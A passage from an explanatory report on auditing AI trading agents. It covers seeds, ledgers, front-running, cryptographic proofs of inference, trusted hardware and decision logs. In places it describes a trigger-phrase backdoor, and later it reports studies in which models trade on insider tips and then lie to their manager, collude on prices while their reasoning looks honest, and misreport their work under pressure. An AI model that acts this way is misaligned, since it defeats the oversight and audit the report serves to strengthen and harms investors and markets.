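danger = a × volatility + b × trading volume

with both measured as multiples of their normal level, and withdraws when the result is above 3. Training chooses the values of a and b.

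In the training data, volatility and volume always rose by the same factor, so when one was four times normal, the other was too. So any a and b that add up to 1 give the same danger score on every day in the data. One training run might end with a = 0.9 and b = 0.1 and another with a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, and no test on data with the same pattern can distinguish the two agents.

Then one night volatility is five times normal, although few people are trading and volume is normal. The first agent withdraws because its score is 4.6, and the second stays because its score is 1.4.

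The agent a developer gets can depend on chance. Training usually starts from random numbers and uses the data in a random order, both set by a number called the random seed. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, tested how much such arbitrary choices matter in image recognition, medical imaging, language and health-record models. Models that scored about equally well on ordinary tests behaved differently in stress tests, even when only the seed differed.

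None of those models traded, but market data probably makes the problem worse. According to the OECD chapter, extreme events are rare, so training data often contains too few of them.

If the developer also published the seed, that would remove much of the randomness but not all of it, because computers round numbers and the order of a sum can change the result. A computer that keeps three significant digits would calculate 1,000 + 4 + 4 as 1,000, because it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 after each addition. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but they split sums among thousands of processors that may finish in a different order each time, and training repeats such sums billions of times.

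Allen and colleagues seem to overstate slightly when they conclude that, for most training, nobody can check a model's weights against the published data and code, even in principle. A developer can force the chips to add numbers in a fixed order, though this slows training, and an auditor could then repeat the training of a small reinforcement-learning agent. Repeating the training of a leading language model would cost far more than almost any auditor could spend.

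An auditor who retrains the agent without such precautions gets a similar agent rather than an exact copy. The deployed agent might fail a crash test that the retrained one passes. According to *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025), a study of medical imaging, differences between seeds raise the amount of evidence needed to show that one model is better than another. A developer who claims that a new version is safer should therefore test several training runs of each version.

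### Why readable weights are not readable reasons

Publishing the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, avoids the seed problem because everyone then has the exact model. An auditor can run it on a false headline or a simulated crash and see what it does.

Reading the weights is much less useful. In the agent above, anyone can see that a = 0.9 means it responds mainly to volatility. But a large language model has billions of weights, a single decision may use most of them, and no single weight stands for "withdraw when the news is bad". Researchers can investigate what happens inside a model, but they still have to do that work after the file is published.

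Someone may also have planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. A trading agent might behave normally for months, then sell cheaply to one wallet whenever a certain phrase appears in the news. An auditor would miss this unless a test happened to include the phrase. According to Allen and colleagues, no generally effective method exists for finding backdoors, even with full access to the weights. A hash would not help either, because the model may already have contained the backdoor when it was hashed.

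### The smart contract and the transactions

The original claim is true for one kind of program, though that kind is not a trading agent. A moving-average rule, for example, can run entirely inside a smart contract that reads its prices from the ledger, so anyone can read the rule, look up the prices and recompute every trade.

A trading agent's model normally runs on a server, and the contract on the ledger receives only the finished instruction. If the contract caps withdrawals at $10,000 a day, the public can confirm that no withdrawal broke the cap. The public should also check whether the owner can replace the contract's code, as many contracts allow. The ledger doesn't show why the agent withdrew the money. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) similarly argues that ledgers can supply payments, lasting identities and spending rules, but that "Blockchain does not make agents trustworthy" and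 owners still need controls and logs outside the ledger.

Transactions on a public ledger do not show whether an AI system was involved. Yu and colleagues examined ten prominent projects, four of which had public addresses, including the Alpha Arena trading contest. They could not confirm that software had made the trades without a person's help in any of the four.

Some of the "AI trades" on public ledgers may be the work of people, and open-source code has not settled which ones. ElizaOS, a free toolkit for building agents, has more than 90 optional plugins, and an agent can trade only if its developer installs the right ones. The toolkit's code is public, but people outside a project can't see which plugins its agent uses. The team behind Virtuals, a platform that had launched more than 17,000 agents, told Yu and colleagues that few of them were technically advanced.

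### What usually stays off the ledger

An LLM agent's decision also depends on its instructions, the news it retrieves, the notes in its memory and the inference that turns them into an order. These usually stay on private servers. Storing long texts on a ledger is expensive because every copy of the ledger has to include them, and an agent may read dozens of pages before each decision.

Running the model on the ledger would be harder still. Every computer that checks transactions would need the hardware to run it, and they would all have to get exactly the same answer.

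The developer could instead post a short statement that a certain model received a certain input and produced a certain order. Allen and colleagues object that the statement alone doesn't prove that the model produced the order, although special hardware or cryptography can. *SoK* (2025), a survey of AI agents on blockchains, found no standard framework for recording an agent's reasons, and called for audit systems that record the risks and criteria an agent considered as well as its actions.

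### A withdrawal at 14:02

At 14:02, an agent withdraws 500 ETH and $1,500,000 from an automated market maker, half of the pool. In June, its owner took the unusual step of posting the training data and code on the ledger, along with a hash of the weights. The model is open-weight, and an outside company runs it for the owner.

The public record shows the address, the amounts, the time and the pool's recent trades. Anyone can calculate that volatility was twice its normal level just before the withdrawal. At least three explanations fit:

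- **A learned volatility rule.** The model learned in training to withdraw when volatility doubles, and it did so.
- **A false headline.** At 14:01 the news feed carried a false report that thieves were draining the pool, and the agent believed it.
- **A silent model update.** At 13:30 the hosting company switched to a newer version of the model without telling the owner. The old version would have stayed in the pool at this level of volatility, but the new one is more cautious.

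The volatility fits the first explanation but doesn't rule out the others. Other traders may have read the same headline and caused the price swings. The hash from June doesn't show which model the hosting company ran in the afternoon, because it would be the same for any model. A person with the wallet's key could also have withdrawn the money by hand.

To separate the three explanations, the owner needs a record of the exact input the model received, the version that ran and the order it produced. The owner can then rerun the decision and change one thing at a time:

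| Rerun | Volatility rule | False headline | Silent update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same input, same version | Withdraws | Withdraws | Withdraws |
| Headline deleted | Withdraws | Stays | Withdraws |
| Volatility set to normal | Stays | Withdraws | Stays |
| Previous version of the model | Withdraws | Withdraws | Stays |

Each explanation produces a different column. If the agent stays both when the headline is gone and when volatility is normal, but the previous version withdraws, the agent probably needed both reasons to leave. The owner should repeat each rerun many times, as in the earlier tests with bad data. The last row also requires the old version, so the owner should keep a copy or have the hosting company agree to keep one.

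The owner's next step depends on why the agent acted. If a volatility rule triggered the action, the rule may be working as intended, though the owner might want a higher threshold. If the agent relied on a false headline, the owner needs a better news feed or a second source. If an unannounced update changed the agent's behavior, the owner has to test the agent again.

A dishonest owner could write a self-serving log after the event. The ledger can make this much harder at little cost. If the agent's software posts a hash of the log entry together with the withdrawal, the owner can't rewrite the entry without an auditor noticing. But the hash doesn't prove that the original entry was true. To check the headline, the auditor would have to compare it with the news provider's own archive.

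### Why owners keep things secret

The OECD chapter notes that traders may deliberately conceal how their models work to protect their competitive advantage and intellectual property. In *Why DeFi agents need a private brain*, Janež makes this argument for agents in decentralised finance (DeFi), financial services that run on smart contracts. If an agent moves money between lending pools to earn the best interest, competitors can see which pools it enters and when, and copy the strategy without paying for the research. Janež works for Oasis, which sells privacy technology for blockchains, but the risk is real, as Gong also notes that other AI agents can trace wallets and follow large movements of liquidity.

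Janež writes that public ledgers make an agent's "brain" essentially public, which seems to contradict Allen and colleagues. Both sides are partly right, because an agent can be easy to exploit but hard to audit. A competitor only has to predict the agent's next trade, and a pattern in its past trades may be enough for that. An auditor has to find out why the agent made a trade, which is harder because the same pattern can have several causes.

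Front-running is a more direct way to profit from a predictable agent. Suppose an agent is about to buy 50 ETH from a pool that holds 1,000 ETH and $3,000,000. The purchase would normally cost about $157,900. A front-runner who knows about it buys 20 ETH first, for about $61,200. The agent's purchase now costs about $164,600 and pushes the price higher, and the front-runner sells the 20 ETH back for about $67,900. The front-runner gains about $6,700 before fees, and the agent pays exactly that much more.

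On many ledgers, a front-runner can already see pending orders. If the agent's strategy is public, the front-runner can run it too and prepare even earlier. Fábrega, Austgen and colleagues (2026) show in *The CoinAlg Bind* that the front-runner only needs to be able to simulate the strategy, not understand it.

The agent could refuse to pay more than, say, $159,000, but in Fábrega and colleagues' model, the front-runner can threaten to make the agent's trades fail, for instance by pushing the price above the agent's limit every time. If the two meet often enough, the agent does better by accepting a worse price and letting the front-runner take a share.

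Secrecy creates a different danger for investors who pool their money behind one agent. An insider who knows its next trade can front-run it, and outsiders may never notice. Fábrega and colleagues call this a bind, because making the strategy public would also lose profit to front-runners. All seven AI-run crypto funds they listed kept their strategies private. They based their experiments on more than a year of real Uniswap trades but assumed a strategy that predicts prices correctly, so an ordinary agent's losses could be quite different.

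The paper by Fábrega and colleagues shares authors with those by Yu and colleagues and Allen and colleagues, so the three are not fully independent evidence. But the arithmetic of front-running is the same whoever presents it, and the OECD had raised the problem of concealed models five years earlier.

Janež also argues that secret strategies would reduce herding, though they would not prevent mistakes that come from a shared model or news source.

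Privacy law is another reason not to publish everything. An agent's instructions may include a customer's income, debts or retirement plans. Under European data protection law, people can sometimes have such data erased, which is very difficult on a ledger. Deutsche Bank and Clifford Chance describe draft guidelines from European regulators that suggest putting only a reference on the ledger and keeping the personal data somewhere the firm can delete it.

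Licences can also prevent publication. An owner who pays for a news service or an exchange's price feed usually has no right to republish it. The two firms note that intellectual property rights may also cover training data. If the owner rents the model from a supplier, the owner has no right to publish its weights.

### Showing the evidence to an auditor

An owner with good reasons to keep a strategy from competitors can still show it to an auditor. Fábrega and colleagues point out that traditional finance does roughly the same. Investment firms may keep their algorithms private, but the law requires them to protect their investors. Many crypto agents fall outside those rules.

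The owner can post the hashes publicly and show the files only to an auditor or regulator. If a log entry is short, a competitor could guess its contents, hash each guess and look for a match. Adding a long random number to the entry before hashing it prevents this. The owner should also number the entries and tie each one to a transaction. Otherwise, the owner could post several versions of the same decision and later reveal only the most flattering one.

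An agent's owner can publish some evidence after a delay. Once the agent has finished buying, publishing its reasons no longer helps anyone front-run that purchase, though it may still help competitors copy the strategy. The owner can publish test results and trading limits sooner, since they usually reveal less.

Yu and colleagues want mature agents to provide signed records of each run, settings that outsiders can audit and logs that link decisions to trades. The OECD chapter suggests that supervisors pay less attention to documents about how a firm developed a model and more to how the model behaves. For the withdrawal at 14:02, a supervisor would ask for the saved input and the four reruns before the training data. The supervisor would still need evidence that the model named in the log was the one that ran.

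## Proving which model ran

The owner of the agent that left the pool at 14:02 had posted a hash of the model in June, but the hash couldn't show which model the hosting company ran that afternoon. The company could attach a cryptographic proof to the model's answer, let outsiders rerun the model and dispute the result, or use a chip that signs a statement of the software it loaded. These options differ widely in cost and delay, and each requires the owner to trust a different party.

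### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. Here the statement is that a particular model produced a given output from a given input, and the secret is the model's weights.

The company first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that ties it to one exact set of weights. After the model answers, a program called a prover goes through the model's arithmetic and generates a proof. Anyone who has the commitment, the input, the output and the proof can run a second program, the verifier, which accepts or rejects the answer without needing the weights.

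The verifier can do far less work than the model did. A language model spends most of its time multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose the company claims that A × B = C, where each table has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns. Recomputing C takes 125 billion multiplications. The verifier can instead pick a random column of 5,000 numbers, r, and compare A × (B × r) with C × r, which takes 75 million. If any entry in C is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ. Real systems use more elaborate versions of this check, which also spare the verifier from handling the full tables.

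Such checks need exact arithmetic, but chips round their results, and the rounding can change from run to run. The company therefore has to convert the model to whole numbers and serve the converted version. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) converted Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model, and found that the converted version picked the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. (Tokens here are words or parts of words, not crypto tokens.) Converted versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on two standard tests, so the conversion seems to change individual answers more than overall ability. A firm should backtest the converted version, since that version will trade.

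Until recently, proofs of this kind were very slow. *DiFR* (2025) cited a proving time of 803 seconds for one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, and an estimate of 18 days for a 2,000-token answer. That estimate is the time for one pass multiplied by the number of tokens. Solberg's system, Sable, instead proves a whole answer in one pass. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced another fast system, FlashProve, in the same month. The table combines Solberg's results with FlashProve figures from Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) and Razzaq's *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026). Each system ran on a single GPU.

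| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-32B, about 32 billion parameters | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them used for each token |
| Longest text | 16,384 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Time to prove one request | 93 seconds for 4,096 tokens, 398 for 16,384 | About 59 seconds for 1,024 tokens |
| Size of the proof | 141 to 362 MB | 19 MB |
| Time to check it | 19 to 40 seconds | 17 seconds |
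| Hides the weights | No | Yes |

Solberg puts the cost at 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens and 28 cents for 16,384. Pogorelec reported that FlashProve uses about 72 times as much GPU time as running the same model normally, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. Solberg says it checks only one token of the answer by default, which could be enough for an agent whose whole answer is "withdraw" or "stay".

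Sable suits only open-weight models, because anyone who collected about 19,000 of its proofs could reconstruct the weights.

An owner who relies on these proofs has to trust the mathematics and the code, but not the hosting company or a chip maker. Anthropic's team used a proof assistant to check FlashProve's protocol, but Pogorelec notes that there is no guarantee that the paper, the checked protocol and the running code all match. The owner also needs the right commitment, and if the model is open-weight, can compute it independently instead of accepting the company's.

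Checking only part of the computation is faster. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the company commits to all of a run's intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds and reveals only those on a path through the network, which a client checks in about 12 milliseconds. An older system that proves the whole computation took 388 seconds to produce a proof for Llama-2-7B. Checking a single path can miss a fault elsewhere, so confidence depends on how many paths the client requests.

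*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), an independent project despite its name, spot-checks the model's ordinary run, so the company doesn't have to convert anything. If a company fakes a share f of the work, the chance that k random checks all miss it is (1 − f)^k. A company that faked half of the work would get past 20 checks about once in a million attempts. But the guarantee only applies above a threshold, by default half of the computation, so it doesn't cover a company that fakes 49%. Lowering the threshold to 10% makes a proof take about 6.6 times as much computation. Even at the default, one proof took 450 seconds on a GPU for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

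### Optimistic verification

Under optimistic verification, an answer stands unless someone shows it is wrong. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a process in which the company puts down a deposit and posts hashes of the weights, input and output to a ledger. Challengers then have a fixed time to rerun the model.

If a challenger gets a clearly different result, the company splits the computation into two parts and posts hashes of each part's inputs and outputs. The challenger picks the first part where the results diverge, and the company splits that part again. For Qwen3-8B, 13 rounds narrow thousands of operations to one. A mathematical check or a vote by a small committee then determines who got that operation right, and the loser forfeits money from their deposit.

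Honest reruns differ slightly because GPUs round numbers in different ways. Yao and colleagues measured the normal differences on four types of GPU and count only larger differences as errors. None of their simulated attacks changed a model's answer while staying within these measured limits. Looser limits based on theory alone let through up to 2.4% of attacks on Qwen3-8B, which is why the committee is sometimes necessary.

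The method added 0.3% to the running time of Qwen3-8B, the largest language model tested. Posting the hashes used about 226,000 gas, the unit in which Ethereum charges fees, and a dispute used about 2.2 million. If a unit of gas costs two billionths of an ETH and ETH trades at $3,000, posting the hashes costs about $1.40 and a dispute about $13. A challenger needs up to about as much computing power as the original run.

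The owner has to trust that at least one capable challenger will rerun the model and that most of the committee is honest. If nobody checks, a false answer stands. Challengers also need access to the weights, so the method mainly suits open-weight models.

*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks a model's answers by rerunning them, and lists trading bots as a use. The system fixes the type of GPU and all the software so that an honest rerun matches the original exactly. It also encrypts the records, and challengers decrypt and rerun them inside trusted hardware, which keeps customers' data private. One honest rerun is enough to detect a false answer, but a fair ruling requires honest behavior from participants who hold at least two thirds of the deposited money.

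Deposits deter cheating only if they are large enough. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) gives the basic condition:

chance of a check × deposit lost ≥ gain from cheating

Yao and colleagues assume that a company usually cheats to save on computing, which might save it a cent per answer. With a trading agent, it could gain much more by faking an order, so a deposit large enough to deter cheating with a chatbot could be far too small. If a false order earns $20,000 and challengers check one answer in 100, the company must stand to lose $2 million if caught.

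### Trusted hardware

Trusted hardware replaces the proof with a chip's signature. As *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains, the chip measures the software loaded at launch and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The owner checks that signature before sending any data. The hardware also encrypts memory, so the company operating the machine can't read or alter what runs on it.

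The signature covers the software loaded at launch, which may not include the model. The approved program therefore has to check the model file's hash itself, or the company could load a different model.

Running a model on protected hardware takes much less computation than a full proof. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025) found that protection reduced throughput on H100 GPUs by 4% to 8%. They also ran a 70-billion-parameter model on protected CPUs. Newer systems also encrypt the links between GPUs, so they can protect models too large for one chip.

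In return, the owner has to trust the manufacturer's keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to attack. Researchers have published attacks that extract secrets from such hardware, and some of these attacks require physical access. Those are a particular problem if a trading firm keeps the machine in its own building, because the people with a reason to fake the record can then reach the chip.

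Trusted hardware has an important advantage for trading because it can run the whole agent and hold the wallet's key, so that only the approved program can sign a transaction. A zero-knowledge proof of inference covers the model's answer but not the software that turns the answer into an order. The owner needs some other way to link the order to the answer, such as a smart contract that releases money only for an order that matches a proved answer.

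### Proofs of training

Unlike these methods or a hash of the training data, a proof of training shows how the model got its weights. *ZKBoost* (2026) defines one for XGBoost, a popular method for making predictions from tables of data. A developer can pass the check only by knowing a dataset and a model that the stated training method produces from it. The dataset and the model stay secret, but commitments to both are public. The training method is not secret because, as *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out, the verifier has to know what it is checking. That paper reports proving times of under a second per training step for a network with 10 million parameters.

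*zkLLMPoT* (2026) extends the idea to language models with up to 13 billion parameters. Proving a 512-token challenge takes from 15.7 seconds for the smallest model to 130.6 seconds for the largest, and committing to the largest takes about half an hour. At the largest model's proving speed, covering a billion tokens of training text would take about eight years on one machine. Leading models train on trillions of tokens, so an auditor can test only samples of a large training run.

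With a proof of training, as with a proof of inference, the auditor has to trust the mathematics and the code. The auditor also has to judge whether the data was any good. A developer could train 20 models honestly, keep the one that looks best in a backtest, and produce a valid proof for it. The owner of an LLM agent usually can't produce a proof of training, because another company trained the model.

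### What an agent registry establishes

All this evidence is more useful if a stranger can find it. ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents on Ethereum and compatible ledgers, went live on 29 January 2026, according to *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025), a survey that has grown since its first version. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes its three registries:

| Registry | What an entry establishes | What it leaves open |
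|---|---|---|
| Identity | Somebody registered an agent and linked it to a description | Whether the agent exists or runs the model described |
| Reputation | An address left feedback | Whether a genuine customer controls the address |
| Validation | A validator recorded a check of the agent's work | Whether the validator was honest and the check was any good |

The validation registry is the natural place to record that an agent's proofs passed, but *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found no working validation registry on the main ledgers it studied. The identity registry has many entries, but its usefulness is limited. Anyone can register, and *Web3 x AI Agents* found single wallets registering many agents and many wallets registering the same agent, a pattern typical of people collecting free token giveaways. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* cites research showing that many entries are placeholders.

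An identity is also a transferable token, so a buyer can acquire an agent's reputation and run a different model under it. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* argues that an identity should link the operator, the model version, the wallet's authority, the permitted tasks and evidence of past behaviour. An investor could check the details in such an entry, but recording them would not verify them.

### Can a $3 million withdrawal wait for a proof?

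The agent at 14:02 had $3 million in the pool. Suppose ETH then falls steadily by 20% over ten minutes, which would cost the agent about $16,700 in impermanent loss if it stayed throughout. If it leaves when the price is r times its starting level, it loses

$1,500,000 × (1 − √r)²

Suppose the smart contract releases the money only after it receives evidence of which model requested the payment. The delays below include the time to check each proof.

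| The withdrawal waits for | Delay | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted hardware | Under a second | Less than $1 |
| FlashProve, 1,024 tokens | 76 seconds | $240 |
| Sable, 4,096 tokens | 111 seconds | $530 |
| Sable, 16,384 tokens | 438 seconds | $8,600 |
| A one-hour challenge period | Longer than the fall | $16,700 |

The loss grows slowly at first, so this withdrawal could wait a minute or two for a proof. A proof for an agent that reads dozens of pages of news might take seven minutes, which would be too long. If the same fall took one minute instead of ten, every full proof in the table would arrive too late.

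The owner can avoid the delay by withdrawing first and proving afterwards which model ran. A fee of 28 cents, or even $13 for a dispute, is then trivial next to $3 million. But a late proof can only expose a bad withdrawal, and the hosting company can be punished by losing its deposit without the transfer being reversed. Waiting for the proof makes more sense when there is no hurry, for instance when the agent is about to send money to an address it has never used before.

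A contract on most ledgers also can't realistically check a 19 MB proof. Someone else would have to check it and sign a short approval, which adds another party to trust. Solberg plans to compress Sable's proofs but has built only parts of the system needed.

Most of the agent's decisions involve no trade. If it checks the pool every minute, it makes 1,440 decisions a day, and proving each one at 6.4 cents costs about $92. A day's proofs also take 37 hours of GPU time, so the owner needs two GPUs to keep up. Proving only the withdrawals is much cheaper, but it can't reveal whether the owner ignored a model output to withdraw.

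### What a perfect proof leaves open

A perfect proof that matched the June version would rule out one of the three explanations for the withdrawal at 14:02, that the hosting company had switched models. The agent could still have left because of the false headline. Song notes that *FlashProve-Next* does not cover whether information from outside tools is true. In *EigenAI*, a request can include hashes of the documents the model read, which can confirm what the headline said but not whether it was true.

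The proof also would not show why the model chose to withdraw, because the verifier confirms only that the arithmetic was right. To learn why, the owner would still need the reruns described earlier.

The proof also covers only one input. If the model had a backdoor like the one described earlier, every ordinary trade would have a valid proof, and so would the cheap sale set off by the trigger phrase.

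An owner can mislead people even with valid proofs. Many models choose their words partly at random, so the owner could run the model 20 times and prove only the answer they wanted. Sable makes this harder by deriving the random choices from a number that the client supplies. But the owner of a trading agent may also be the client, and could change a word of the input and try again. Someone else should supply the number, and the agent's software should log every run before anyone sees the answer.

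Despite these limits, the earlier tests depend on proofs of identity. Pogorelec points out that an outside evaluator cannot confirm that the model it tested is the one a company serves. A stress test in June is weak evidence about a trade in September if the hosting company has changed the model in between. If each trade came with a proof, the owner would see an unannounced update at the next trade and know to test again. A regulator could go further and allow only approved models, which Razzaq reports is one of the uses Anthropic has in mind.

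The proof identifies the model, but the test results also depended on the agent's instructions and memory. Both are part of the model's input, so an auditor with the full input can check whether the instructions match the tested ones. Scheduled retests are still necessary because of the memory.

A supervisor could demand proofs for 30 past trades picked at random, rather than for every trade. If the firm had used an untested model for 10% of its trades, there would be a 96% chance that at least one of the 30 would fail. At 28 cents each, the proofs would cost $8.40, but the firm could produce them only if it had kept the exact inputs.

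## Reconstructing why an agent made a trade

A proof can establish which model ran, but after a loss a reviewer also has to find out what information the agent had when it placed the order, why it placed it and who authorised it. The reviewer usually didn't build the agent and may be working months later. Ren and colleagues propose that the evidence should allow someone who has only the records, and not the agent's own explanation, to reconstruct the decision.

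### A false upgrade in memory

Their example is an invented trade in Nvidia, the chip maker. On Day 1, an altered headline, "NVDA upgraded", reaches an agent's news feed, and the agent writes a note in its memory that Nvidia's outlook is positive. The agent buys 2,000 shares on Day 3 and orders another 1,000 on Day 5, but the broker fills only 800 of them. On Day 9, a loss prompts a review.

If the reviewer asks the agent why it made the trade, it says that the upgrade pointed to a higher price and that it was 90% confident. It may have written exactly that at the time, but the upgrade never happened, and the headline is missing from the news provider's feed. The agent's memory also lists a holding of 3,000 shares, while the broker's statement lists 2,800. The agent's past predictions at 90% confidence came true only 60% of the time.

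The reviewer has to trace the fault back from the Day 5 order to the note, and then to the headline. The reviewer also has to trace it forward from the note to the orders on Days 3 and 5, leaving out a Day 4 bond trade that had nothing to do with Nvidia. This is possible only if software logged when the agent wrote each note and which later decisions it read the note for. Ren and colleagues found no agent design that records this. Without such a log, a firm would have to distrust every decision since Day 1.

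Tracing the reason for a trade is harder when several agents work as a team, because one may read the headline and another place the order. Who&When, a 2025 test by Zhang, Yin and colleagues, covers failed runs by teams of agents outside finance. The best method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the decisive step only 14.2% of the time.

### Ten signals and five levels of evidence

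Ren and colleagues list ten signals that a firm should record. The table orders them from most to least often recorded in existing studies.

| Signal | In the Nvidia trade |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and confidence | "Upgrade signals upside", at 90% |
| Time-stamped inputs | The headline, its source and when it arrived |
| Model version and configuration | The model and instructions behind each order |
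| Messages between agents | An analyst agent passing the positive outlook to a trader agent |
| Evaluation over time | 90% predictions that came true 60% of the time |
| State and memory | The note, written on Day 1 and read on Days 3 and 5 |
| Order linked to intent | The Day 5 order, tied to the note and to a check against the mandate |
| Human intervention | The approval that released the Day 5 order |
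| External records | The broker's 2,800 shares against the agent's 3,000 |
| Identical-input replay | Whether the Day 5 decision repeats when someone reruns it |

Reconstructing one decision requires a record of at least five things: the inputs, the reasoning, the link from order to intent, the model version and any human intervention. None of the studies in the survey records all five, and the most complete record three. Alpha Arena, a contest with real money, kept the inputs, reasoning and order links, for example.

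That count is provisional, because one person did the coding and often worked from summaries. It also covers only research papers, and a bank's private logs could be more complete. Still, the order of the table shows that researchers mostly save the text a model produces anyway, and seldom save the approvals and outside records needed to check whether that text is true.

The survey also ranks evidence roughly as an auditor would, from weakest to strongest:

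1. The agent's own account, including its reasoning and stated confidence.
2. The firm's internal records, such as logs of orders, tool calls and memory.
3. Reruns of the decision and stress tests.
4. Inspection of the model's internal workings.
5. Confirmation from outside, such as a broker's statement or a public ledger.

The levels rank records by how far to trust them, not by how much they explain. Even a detailed log belongs at the bottom level if the agent can edit it. A broker's statement is excellent evidence that the agent bought 800 shares on Day 5, but it doesn't show why, so a reviewer needs records from several levels.

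### Why the agent's reasons are weak evidence

When someone asks an LLM agent why it bought a share, the model writes new text that fits the question, and this text need not match the calculation that produced the order. Reasoning that the model wrote before the order is closer to the decision but can also mislead. Some developers train models with rewards based on trading profit, and Ren and colleagues point out that this also shapes the reasoning. They cite a 2025 test by AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues in which models' explanations of which inputs had mattered in a financial classification task did not match the inputs that had driven their answers.

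#### The insider tip

In the best-known example of a false explanation, from 2023, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had GPT-4 manage a simulated portfolio, pressured it to perform and gave it an insider tip that would have been illegal to trade on. GPT-4 traded on the tip in most runs, then usually gave its manager a different reason for the trade. The strongest instruction against illegal trading reduced the rate of such trading to almost zero.

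*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that the experiment doesn't show that the model formed its own intention to deceive, because the prompt supplied both the role and the goal. This objection matters for theories of AI deception but much less for a reviewer, because an investigation that relies on a false report to the manager will go wrong whatever the model intended.

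*When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on seven open-weight models newer than GPT-4, which worked alone and in teams of three. In each team, one agent gathered information, one recommended a strategy, and one made the trade and reported to the manager.

| Share of all runs | One agent | Team of three |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Misled the manager, and kept to the story when asked directly | 31.0% | 62.2% |

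Most agents that traded on the tip also lied about it, whether they worked alone or in a team. Teams did worse mainly because they made the illegal trade more often. A firm that splits a job between agents so they can check one another should test whether they do.

In one run, a Llama model wrote in its private reasoning that it needed "to formulate a deceptive response", then told the manager that its algorithms had spotted market trends. Reasoning logs are worth keeping because they sometimes contain admissions like this, but the absence of one doesn't prove that the agent acted honestly.

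Onyame and colleagues trained the models on general examples of honesty, none involving insider trading. The rate of sustained deception then fell from 31% to 6% for single agents and from 62% to 15% for teams. An automated judge scored the runs, and the models were smaller than the leading ones.

*DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested more capable models, though not on trading. It gave each model pairs of tasks that differed only in whether something encouraged dishonesty, such as a threat, a reward, weak checking or a conflicting goal. A model counted as deceptive if it misrepresented its own work, for instance by reporting a successful download after a tool's output had shown that the file didn't exist.

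| Deception rate | Reporting tool results: neutral | With encouragement | Long tasks: neutral | With encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6-Sol | 2.2% | 36.8% | 1.5% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.3% | 36.0% | 58.3% | 83.3% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6.0% | 54.8% | 3.1% | 99.6% |

The judge was another language model, but it agreed with people on 97% of a sample of 100. The researchers built the tasks to tempt the models, so these rates are not estimates of how often a trading agent lies. They do show that a low rate in calm conditions is a poor guide to the rate under pressure. A trading agent that has to report a recent loss faces at least some of the same pressures.

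#### When accurate reasoning hides the problem

An explanation can also be accurate and still fail to warn a reviewer. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, had nine language models set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. They scored collusion as

collusion score = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

so 0 means full competition and 1 means that the sellers earn as much as a single monopolist. Lee and Park then compared the causes each model named in its reasoning with the causes that a statistical analysis found in its prices. If colluding models hid their methods, their reasoning should have matched their behaviour badly.

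With two sellers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 colluded the most of the nine models, scoring 0.98, and its reasoning matched its behaviour relatively poorly. GPT-5 scored 0.56 for collusion, but its reasoning was the most accurate of the nine. Across the models, collusion had no significant relationship with how accurately the reasoning matched behaviour. A monitor that looked for dishonest reasoning would have passed GPT-5, which could truthfully describe how it responded to a rival's price while keeping its own price too high.

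Reading the text was of some use, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 often stated its cooperative intent openly. Nine models are also too few to rule out a moderate relationship, and the agents were selling products instead of trading shares. Still, the result is a good reason not to rely on an agent's written reasoning alone. Lee and Park suggest adding checks on profits and on responses to rivals, similar to the collusion tests described earlier.

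### Running the decision again

A replay gives the agent the saved input from an earlier decision to see whether it makes the same choice. In a frozen replay, the software also returns the saved reply to each tool call. In a live rerun, the agent calls its tools again, and a price or news search may return something new. A reviewer should therefore start with a frozen replay, but if the agent makes a tool call it didn't make the first time, there is no saved reply to return.

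A language model can give different answers to the same input, even when temperature, the setting that controls deliberate randomness, is zero. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) measured how often models repeated their decisions on three financial tasks, with more than 4,700 runs in the version the survey cites. Leading models did so 50% to 96% of the time. Some small models were almost perfectly repeatable but made the right decision in only 20% to 42% of cases.

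A later revision dropped one task, on portfolio limits, because its totals and labels were inconsistent. The remaining 2,957 runs covered compliance alerts and data errors. Models hosted by Google and Anthropic reached the same decision in every rerun for 64% to 94% of cases, but called the same tools in the same order for only 20% to 70%. The models date from 2025 and none was trading, so a firm should measure how often its own agent repeats its decisions and tool calls.

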